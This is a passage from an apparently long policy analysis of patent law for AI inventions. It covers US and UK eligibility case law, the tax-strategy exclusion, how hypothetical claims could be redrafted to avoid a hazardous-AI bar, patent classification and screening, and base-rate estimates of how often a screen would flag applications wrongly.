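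*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) made the form of a claim matter much less. The patents covered using a computer as a middleman so that neither side of a trade risked paying without being paid. The owner claimed a method, a system and a storage medium, and the Court rejected all three because they added only an ordinary computer to an old business idea. According to *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, lower courts had disagreed so much about the system and medium claims that the outcome was in doubt. Under *Alice*, a judge or examiner asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept".

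Applicants now try to show a technical improvement, meaning that the program makes a computer or other technology work better. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) describes examples from the patent office's 2024 guidance on AI. A general method of using a neural network to find anomalies in data is ineligible, but a chip with artificial neurons arranged in a particular way is eligible. A method that uses the network to detect malicious internet traffic and then blocks it is also eligible, because the added step turns an abstract idea into an improvement in network security.

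Two decisions in 2025 clarified when machine learning inventions are eligible for patents. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is ineligible unless the patent discloses an improvement to the machine learning itself. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a Google DeepMind application for a method of training one model on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. A review panel led by the head of the patent office found the method eligible because it improved how the model worked, and warned that categorically excluding AI inventions would endanger America's lead. The panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place. In December 2025 the office told examiners to follow *Desjardins* and announced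 changes to their manual, so they entered 2026 applying the decision alongside the 2019 and 2024 guidance.

These rulings favour general methods such as claim A, which resembles the method in *Desjardins*. New uses for an existing model face the harder test in *Recentive*, and they are usually easier to connect to a particular harm.

### Programs "as such" in Europe

The European Patent Convention excludes programs for computers, but only "as such". Since 2006 the European Patent Office has taken this to mean that any physical hardware in a claim, however ordinary, is enough to avoid the exclusion. British courts used a stricter test until February 2026, when the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) adopted the European approach.

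That case concerned a neural network that recommends music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The judges rejected the applicant's argument that a neural network is not a program, because a network is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. But they held that the exclusion did not apply, since a network has to run on some kind of hardware. DLA Piper's *Patentability of AI the Supreme Court perspective on Emotional Perception* (2026) adds that the claims also mentioned a database, a communication network and a user's device. Browne Jacobson's *Supreme Court aligns patentability test with EPO in Emotional Perception case* explains that a claim can now avoid the exclusion merely by referring to a computer or a storage medium.

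The harder test comes later, in what the court called an "intermediate step". The examiner sets aside any feature that does not contribute to the invention's technical character, and considers only the remaining features when deciding whether the invention is new and inventive. The court did not apply this step and sent the case back to the patent office.

In 2022 a European appeal board refused a Mitsubishi application for a neural network with fewer connections than usual, because the claim did not tie the network to a technical purpose. European applicants therefore have good reason to name a specific use, such as recognising faults in a machine, and this gives an examiner a little evidence of purpose.

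An exclusion for "hazardous AI techniques as such" would be almost useless if courts read it the same way. Claim C already includes an isolated copy of a program, which has to run on a computer, and any applicant could add a processor to claim A.

### How applicants responded to *Alice*

*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a study by two patent office economists, measured how US examiners responded to the *Alice* decision. It compared examiners' first responses to applications in 33 classes of technology where courts had considered the abstract-ideas rule with those in 382 classes where courts had not.

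| First responses that included an eligibility rejection | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* |
|---|---|---|
| 33 affected classes | 21.1% | 28.3% |
| Other classes | 5.4% | 6.2% |

The decision raised the rejection rate in the affected classes by an estimated 4.7 percentage points, or about one extra rejection for every 21 applications. This estimate allows for differences between examiners and applications. Relative to the other classes, the likelihood of a rejection had risen by 31% after eighteen months. The increase was 1.7 percentage points larger for an application whose language was one standard deviation more abstract.

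New guidance reversed much of this without a change in the statute. In the most affected technologies, the share of first responses with such a rejection fell from about 35% in April 2018 to less than 20% in early 2019, according to Mondaq's *USPTO reports sharp drop in 101/Alice rejections following recent initiatives* (2020). Toole and Pairolero found that the likelihood of such a rejection in the affected classes had fallen by 25% a year after the January 2019 guidance.

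To exclude the effect of redrafting, the economists left out applications filed after each change, so these figures reflect examiners' behavior more than applicants'. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) also covers later applications. Among business methods, eligibility rejections made up 26% of examiners' final decisions before *Alice*. After the ruling, they made up 74% for applications already on file and 50% for those written later.

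Better drafting probably explains some of that gap, but the inventors with the weakest cases may also have stopped applying. Monthly filings on business methods fell by 38% after the decision, although part of that fall may only reflect late applications that had not yet reached an examiner. In bioinformatics, which uses software to analyse biological data, applicants also changed their wording, but they could not tell what the Court wanted, and later applications had even more trouble than earlier ones.

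Some lawyers try to influence which examiners get an application by how they word it. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes a strategy of stressing technical features in the title, abstract and first claim to keep an application out of the business-method class. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) warns that the choice of examining unit can nearly decide whether a patent issues. MBHB's *Claiming Artificial Intelligence* gives AI applicants similar advice about claim terms.

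A cryptography applicant could gain from how a claim is worded, because some patent office units examine cryptography as a business method and others as computer security. For applications filed before *Alice*, Kesan and Wang estimate that the office's guidance on the ruling made business-method applicants about 35 times more likely to fail to overcome an eligibility rejection, and security applicants about three times more likely. The inventions in the two groups may have differed, so the gap may not be due to wording alone.

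Nobody seems to have measured how many applicants reword claims for this reason. Applications in the main business-method class fell by 52.4% after *Alice*, according to Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice*, but that figure doesn't distinguish abandoned ideas from ideas filed under another description. In *Bilski* (2010), the Supreme Court held that tying a method to a machine, or to the transformation of an article, was not the only test of eligibility, but examiners kept relying on that test for business methods. Maslar and Mehta (2016) did find strong signs that applicants adapted to the examiners' practice.

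### The tax-strategy exclusion

Congress recently wrote an exclusion that depends on purpose. By 2011 the patent office had granted well over a hundred patents on ways to reduce tax. One covered placing stock options in a particular kind of trust, and its owner had sued an insurance executive for allegedly doing so. Accountants objected that taxpayers should not need a licence to use the tax code.

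Under section 14 of the America Invents Act, a strategy for reducing, avoiding or deferring tax is "deemed insufficient to differentiate a claimed invention from the prior art", rather than declared unpatentable. An examiner treats the strategy as already known and looks for anything else that is new. A claim therefore fails if its only new element is a trust arrangement for avoiding tax, but a claim to a faster database can still pass even if tax advisers use it.

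The tax strategy exclusion has two exceptions. One protects the part of an invention "used solely for preparing a tax or information return or other tax filing". The other protects software used solely for financial management, as long as it can be separated from any tax strategy. The word "solely" narrows these exceptions, so a second use hurts the applicant, whereas in the atomic weapons bar it narrows the exclusion itself. If a program fills in tax returns and also advises customers when to sell shares to reduce their tax bills, the form-filling part is exempt, but the examiner ignores the advice when deciding what is new.

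An applicant can still try to hide an invention's purpose. Software that sells losing shares and buys similar ones reduces tax on gains elsewhere, but the application could describe the same trades as a way to keep a portfolio close to its target. The exclusion works only if the examiner recognises the tax strategy.

No published count seems to show how the exclusion affected filings. Any such count would be hard to interpret because *Alice* was decided less than three years after the exclusion, and monthly filings on business methods in finance fell by 58% after that decision, according to Kesan and Wang.

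The drafting technique is worth copying because applicants have no reason to claim a hazardous feature that the examiner will disregard. Under a similar AI rule, the examiner would disregard claim B's option to reward toxicity and judge the rest as ordinary drug-discovery software. But a patent on the rest would still cover the reversed program, and the rule would do little about claims A and D, in which the potentially hazardous feature is also the invention.

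### Redrafting claim C

The system in Claim C uses a language model to find inputs that break a program's security, and reports the ones that succeed. An applicant can avoid a sole-use, purpose or list-based exclusion without changing the product.

Claim C passes a simple sole-use test, so suppose Congress adopts a stricter one that ignores research and defence. The applicant then needs a use outside security, and can get one by making the claim broader:

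> **Claim C1.** A system comprising a language model and an isolated copy of a target program, the system configured to: (a) read the program's code; (b) propose inputs expected to make the program violate a specified rule; (c) run those inputs on the copy; and (d) report each input that succeeds and the error it reveals.

A shop could use this system to check that its billing program never issues a negative invoice. A security rule is one kind of specified rule, so C1 covers everything that claim C covered, as well as ordinary bug-finding. However, C1 is less likely to be new, because programmers have long used software that generates test inputs. Drafters usually guard against this risk by adding a narrower claim, but one limited to security rules would fall under the exclusion.

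Now suppose the exclusion covers inventions "primarily designed to find ways of breaking into software". The applicant could add a repair:

> **Claim C2.** A system for repairing software, comprising a language model and an isolated copy of a target program, the system configured to perform steps (a) to (d) of claim C and to (e) propose a change to the code and confirm that the input no longer succeeds.

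The words "for repairing software" hardly narrow the claim, since US courts often give no limiting effect to a statement of intended use in a claim's opening phrase. Step (e) does narrow it. The owner can sue a rival that sells automatic repair, but not a rival that finds flaws and leaves customers to repair them, or a criminal who only wants to find a way in.

The applicant might recover some of the lost claim scope later. While the first application is pending, US law lets the applicant file another with the same specification and effective date and seek broader claims in it. Step (e) may also be good drafting for reasons unrelated to the exclusion. After *Recentive*, a claim that applies an ordinary language model to software testing looks vulnerable, and the repair in step (e) makes it easier to show a technical improvement. An examiner cannot tell from step (e) whether the applicant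 added it to avoid the hazard exclusion or to satisfy *Alice*.

A list would call for a different change. Suppose it includes "systems in which a language model reads a program's code, proposes inputs to break its security, runs them on a copy and reports the inputs that succeed". The applicant can remove the last feature:

> **Claim C3.** A system comprising a language model and an isolated copy of a target program, the system configured to perform steps (a) to (c) of claim C and to (d) report the location in the code of each flaw that an input reveals.

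In patent claims, "comprising" means "including at least", so a rival's system that reports the flaw's location infringes C3 even if it also supplies a working input. The owner loses coverage only of systems that report working inputs without the flaw's location.

Congress could close that gap by excluding every claim broad enough to cover a listed system, whether or not the claim mentions all the system's features. The applicant would then have to add "wherein the system does not output any input that succeeds", and would lose the right to sue rivals whose products do output such inputs. But the same rule would exclude many harmless claims. It would exclude Claim A, which covers training any neural network, including the language model in a listed system. It would also exclude a claim to a faster processor if the list covered the computer running the model.

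All three versions could have nearly the same specification as claim C, so the published instructions for finding software flaws would hardly change. Other applicants would probably copy any wording that worked, as Judge Miller expected in *Brueckner*.

### Rules against avoidance

**Substance over form.** An examiner could judge an invention by what it essentially does, however the applicant words the claim. C1, C2 and C3 would then all be systems for finding inputs that break programs. *Alice* takes this approach, and *A Realistic Perspective on post-Alice Software Patent Eligibility* (IPWatchdog, 2018) says the Supreme Court's warnings about the "draftsman's art" made judges and examiners hyper-vigilant.

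The drawback was that examiners' decisions became less consistent. Toole and Pairolero measured how much examiners in the same technology differed in their rates of eligibility rejection. In the affected classes, that variation rose by 26% in the eighteen months after *Alice*, relative to the other classes, and fell by 44% in the year after the 2019 guidance. The affected classes, which the economists deliberately defined broadly, included elevators, antennas and drilling. One examiner might have rejected a harmless invention that another would have accepted as eligible, and the applicant would have had to pay a lawyer to respond.

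Hazard would probably be harder to judge consistently than abstractness, because examiners applying *Alice* could compare each claim with published court decisions, while a new exclusion would start with none. The first applicants rejected under it would pay for the appeals that produced the first decisions.

Shahshahani (2025), in *Against the Abstract-Ideas Exclusion*, argues that the patents courts threw out quickly under *Alice* were bad because they were obvious, and that courts should have rejected them on that ground. Obviousness can screen out bad software patents but not hazardous techniques, because a dangerous method may be highly inventive.

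Examiners could read the whole specification and compare the claims with its examples, as they might under a purpose test. They could then question a version of claim C2 whose examples all described break-ins. An applicant can avoid this by choosing different examples. US law still requires inventors to describe the best way they know of carrying out an invention, but since 2011 courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for omitting it.

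The rule would also discourage applicants from disclosing risks. A security company that described how criminals might misuse its system, and how to prevent it, would give examiners evidence for a refusal. Its lawyer would advise leaving the warning out, and readers of the patent would lose the page most useful for safety. For a different reason, Just Security already urges people to describe the same software differently. It advises against comparing AI with human thought, because the comparison invites examiners to reject an invention as a mental process.

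**Extending the exclusion to equivalents.** A list could also cover techniques that do substantially the same thing in substantially the same way to reach the same result. US courts already use a similar test to decide whether a product just outside a claim's wording still infringes. Applied to claim D, the test might cover agents that pause only once a week for an engineer's approval, but it would also raise doubts about agents that pause every hour or after every tenth experiment. Companies that added real supervision would have to prove that it made a substantial difference.

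**Limiting the owner to the claim's wording.** Under the doctrine of equivalents, courts can also give an owner more than the claim literally covers. For example, the owner of C3 might sue a rival whose system reports only working inputs, arguing that a working input leads an engineer straight to the flaw. Under *Festo* (2002), an applicant who narrows a claim during examination to obtain a patent is presumed to have given up what the change removed. That presumption would not apply to an applicant who filed C3 with its present wording from the start. Congress could therefore provide that no owner may use equivalents to reach an excluded technique.

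Applicants with harmless inventions would lose little under such a rule, because few infringement cases depend on equivalents. But like a rule modelled on section 151(b), it would leave the specification public and let the rival sell the excluded system without paying royalties.

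## Classifying and screening AI applications

To apply a bar on hazardous AI techniques, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) would have to pick out the few applications that might fall under it from the hundreds of thousands it receives each year, and pass them to people able to judge them. The office already sorts applications by subject and screens them for nuclear and military secrets. But the subject categories group harmless and dangerous AI methods together, and the list used for screening covers AI mainly where an application mentions a military use.

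### Class codes

The US and European patent offices share a subject index, the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). An application can have several codes, one for each aspect of the invention. In early 2022 there were 674 codes at the four-character level, according to Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*. An official looking for patents on nuclear explosives can start with one of these, G21J, but no code is reserved for hazardous AI.

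The code closest to AI in general is G06N, "computing arrangements based on specific computational models". It includes neural networks and other machine learning, but also quantum computers. Much applied AI is classified elsewhere, because speech and image recognition have their own codes. The sample claims would probably receive these codes.

| Claim | Likely main code | Typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
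| A: selecting training examples | G06N 3/08, learning methods | Any new way of training a neural network |
| B: generating molecules | G16C 20/50, molecular design | Drug discovery |
| C: finding software flaws | G06F 21/57, which includes assessing vulnerabilities | Commercial security scanners |
| D: agents doing AI research | G06N 3/08 or G06N 20, machine learning | Automatic tuning of models |

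A bar limited to G06N would cover claims A and D but might miss B and C unless an official gave them a second code for the models they use. The codes also change. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) report in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* that they had to rewrite code searches from a few years earlier because the offices had replaced many of the AI codes.

### Four counts of AI patents

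Economists who count AI patents often supplement patent classification codes with other evidence or replace them. Hötte and colleagues compared four methods on US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | What makes a patent count as AI | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | A listed term anywhere in the text | 67,187 |
| Science citations | A citation to at least one paper in the field of AI | 178,004 |
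| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | Class codes, keywords or a combination | 158,652 |
| USPTO | The prediction of a machine-learning model | 595,047 |

A keyword search misses inventions whose drafters used words other than the search terms. The citation method relies on a database in which 99.5% of the matches between patents and papers are correct, but it misses patents that cite no science, and only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 cited any.

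The four methods together found 735,565 patents, but only 10,859 of them, about 1.5%, appeared in all four sets. For any pair of methods, the patents found by both were roughly a fifth or less of those found by either. Differences in set size explain part of this low overlap. The USPTO set is almost nine times as large as the keyword set, so even if it contained every patent in the keyword set, the two would overlap by only 11%. But size cannot explain why only a sixth of the patents in the smallest set appear in all the others.

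*Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) also used WIPO's codes and phrases and found 132,000 US patents granted between 1976 and 2019. That is fewer than Hötte and colleagues found with the WIPO method over a shorter period, probably because this search looked for the phrases only in titles.

An economist can use several counts of AI patents and check whether the conclusions hold across them, as Hötte and colleagues recommend, but a patent office has to decide whether each application counts as AI. If the office required all four methods to agree, it would review one patent for every 68 it would review if any one method were enough.

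### The patent office's dataset

The largest of the four sets comes from the AI Patent Dataset, which the USPTO first released in 2021. It divides AI into eight component technologies: machine learning, computer vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation (methods that mutate candidate solutions and keep the best). A separate model for each component estimates the probability that a document contains it. A document normally counts as AI if any of the eight estimates reaches 50%.

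The precision of such a model is the share of flagged documents that contain AI, and its recall is the share of documents containing AI that it flags. On 368 documents from outside its training data, the first version had a precision of about 41% and a recall of about 38%. Patent examiners had a recall of 82% on such a sample but a precision of 35%, so they flagged about 2.3 times as many documents as contained AI. The WIPO method and similar searches have higher precision but lower recall, according to Pairolero and colleagues.

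The 2023 update uses a better language model and adds training documents that were hard to classify. Its reported precision of 68% and recall of 79% come from just 30 documents on which the old and new versions disagreed. In a second check, three reviewers each read a different set of 100 documents that only the new version had labelled as AI. Overall they accepted 39% of the labels, but one reviewer accepted 20% and another 59%. Random samples of that size would hardly ever differ so much by chance. Pairolero and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have differed because many applications describe programs that receive and process data, and it is hard to tell when such a program amounts to AI.

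The first version also labels far fewer US patents and published applications up to 2020 as AI than the second, about 1.5 million compared with 2.3 million. (An invention can appear twice, as an application and as a patent.) At a threshold chosen to make the total more accurate, the first version labels nearly 150,000 documents published in 2020 as AI. The update extends to 2023, which is still the last year listed in USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, a catalogue entry that the government updated in July 2026. The official data therefore stop before agents like those in claim D became common.

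A lack of examples would limit a model for hazardous AI more than speed would. One server classified all 15.4 million documents in about eleven days. But for evolutionary computation, the developers had only 101 clear examples, plus a few dozen harder ones. In tests, the resulting model found 27% of the relevant documents, and only 21% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Nobody seems to have labelled even that many examples of hazardous AI among patent applications.

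### How nuclear applications reach the Department of Energy

Nuclear screening relies on designated staff, who check every application on arrival, including provisional ones, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the examiners' manual. Examiners must also watch for sensitive material that an applicant adds later, and no patent can issue until the application has cleared this review.

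USPTO staff report an application to the Department of Energy if it appears or purports to disclose an atomic energy invention. Under the rule quoted in USPTO's *Statements to DOE and NASA*, reporting an application is not a determination that the invention is useful or that it falls within the nuclear categories.

If the invention is useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy, the applicant must also state under oath how it came about and whether the work was part of a contract with the Department of Energy. The patent office first requests this statement informally and suggests a reply within 45 days. If that fails, the office sets a 30-day deadline and treats the application as abandoned if no proper statement arrives. The statement helps the government find inventions it may own, so it covers facts that the applicant knows and a contract can confirm.

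The bar is much narrower than this first step, so most of the applications that the Department of Energy sees can still become patents. An AI bar could copy this arrangement, but it would need a counterpart to the department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy review

The same screening also covers military secrets, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. According to USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), the office shows an application to the defence agencies if publication "might be detrimental" to national security, and issues a secrecy order if an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental". The order blocks both the patent and publication while it lasts. It applies to the invention itself, and so to any later application that discloses a significant part of it. A patent bar alone would leave the office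 free to publish the refused application.

Screeners work from a list of sensitive subjects. A declassified version, the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971, with later additions), has 22 groups, from explosives to protective equipment. Some entries set a numerical threshold, such as the one for solar generators that are more than 20% efficient, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now exceed. Others depend on what the applicant wrote. The entry for computer systems with AI applies only "where military use is specified", so it would cover none of the sample claims, and an applicant with a military use in mind could avoid it by not mentioning that use.

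The list also has a catch-all entry for any new method that "may be used for military purposes" and performs far beyond the state of the art. A screener could refer claim A under that entry if the applicant reported a very large reduction in computation. The entry can be this vague because a referral only leads to a second reading.

The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), part of the Pentagon, sends applications to reviewers in the armed services and defence agencies, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. DTSA also coordinates updates to the list, so the current entry on AI may be different. The Department of Defense's *DoD Patent Security Review Process* (2010) requires reviewers who know whether disclosure would be harmful, and an annual review of each secrecy order. An applicant can petition against an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

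The defence agencies do not see applications for inventions made outside the United States. This limit suits secrecy orders, because an American order could not keep a foreign laboratory's work secret. A patent bar would have to cover foreign inventions too, so its screeners would need to see more applications than the defence agencies do now.

### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose the office receives 100,000 AI applications, 100 of them hazardous. A first screen catches 90% of the hazardous applications and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

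| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are right. The screen's error rate is low, but harmless applications outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. If the office refused every flagged application, it would deny patents to about 55 harmless inventions for each hazardous one. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 harmless applications.

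These assumed error rates are generous. The USPTO's first model and its examiners both had much higher error rates when deciding whether a document contains AI, which is easier than deciding whether the method is hazardous.

### What a second review would need

A second group of reviewers would have to read all 5,085 flagged applications. At eight hours each, that is about 40,700 hours, or a year's work for 23 people. The patent office employs thousands of examiners and could assign 23 to this work.

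Accuracy would be harder. If the reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as the first screen, they would confirm 81 of the hazardous applications and about 250 of the harmless ones, so three refusals in four would still be wrong. For most refusals to be right, the reviewers would have to wrongly confirm fewer than 1.6% of the harmless applications they read. The calculation also assumes that mistakes at the two stages are unrelated, but if the first screen flags a vaccine application because it mentions pathogens, the second reviewer may confirm it for the same reason.

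Reviewers would therefore have to know how to test models for hacking or weapons knowledge, and be able to ask applicants for test results and training details that the first screen lacked. Requiring sworn answers, as the nuclear procedure does, would give applicants a reason to be truthful. Before the bar took effect, the office could give several reviewers the same applications and measure how often they disagreed. The gap between 20% and 59% in the AI dataset suggests that they would disagree often at first.

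Hazardous applications that the screen missed would be very hard to count. In the hypothetical, only ten of the 94,915 unflagged applications are hazardous, so an audit of 1,000 unflagged applications would most likely find no hazardous ones. The office could not tell from that result whether the screen had missed ten or fifty. The number missed would probably rise as applicants learned which words trigger a flag, since some already choose their wording to avoid strict examiners.

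### A bar by applicant

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026* (2026) would make nearly all of this work unnecessary, because an official would only check the applicant's name against three federal lists. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in June.

The check can be harder than that because the bill also covers a listed company's subsidiaries, affiliates, successors and assigns (those it transfers a patent to). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)* (2026), warns that even indirect ties could expose a company and advises immediate checks. But ownership is usually documented.

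Listed companies could still file applications, and the office would still examine them, but not by any fast-track procedure. The bill does not prevent publication. The President could waive the ban for up to 180 days at a time after finding no "essential security interest" in applying it. IPWatchdog quotes Frank Cullen of the Council for Innovation Promotion, who objects that other countries might retaliate against American inventors, including by misappropriating their technology.

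The Office of Congressman Scott Fitzgerald (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, presents the bill as a way to counter China's influence on the US patent system. It is a poor way to find hazardous technology. Suppose that listed companies file 2,000 of the 100,000 applications in the hypothetical, and that their applications are no more likely than others to be hazardous. The patent office would then refuse two of the 100 hazardous applications along with 1,998 harmless ones, and the other 98 hazardous applications would go through.
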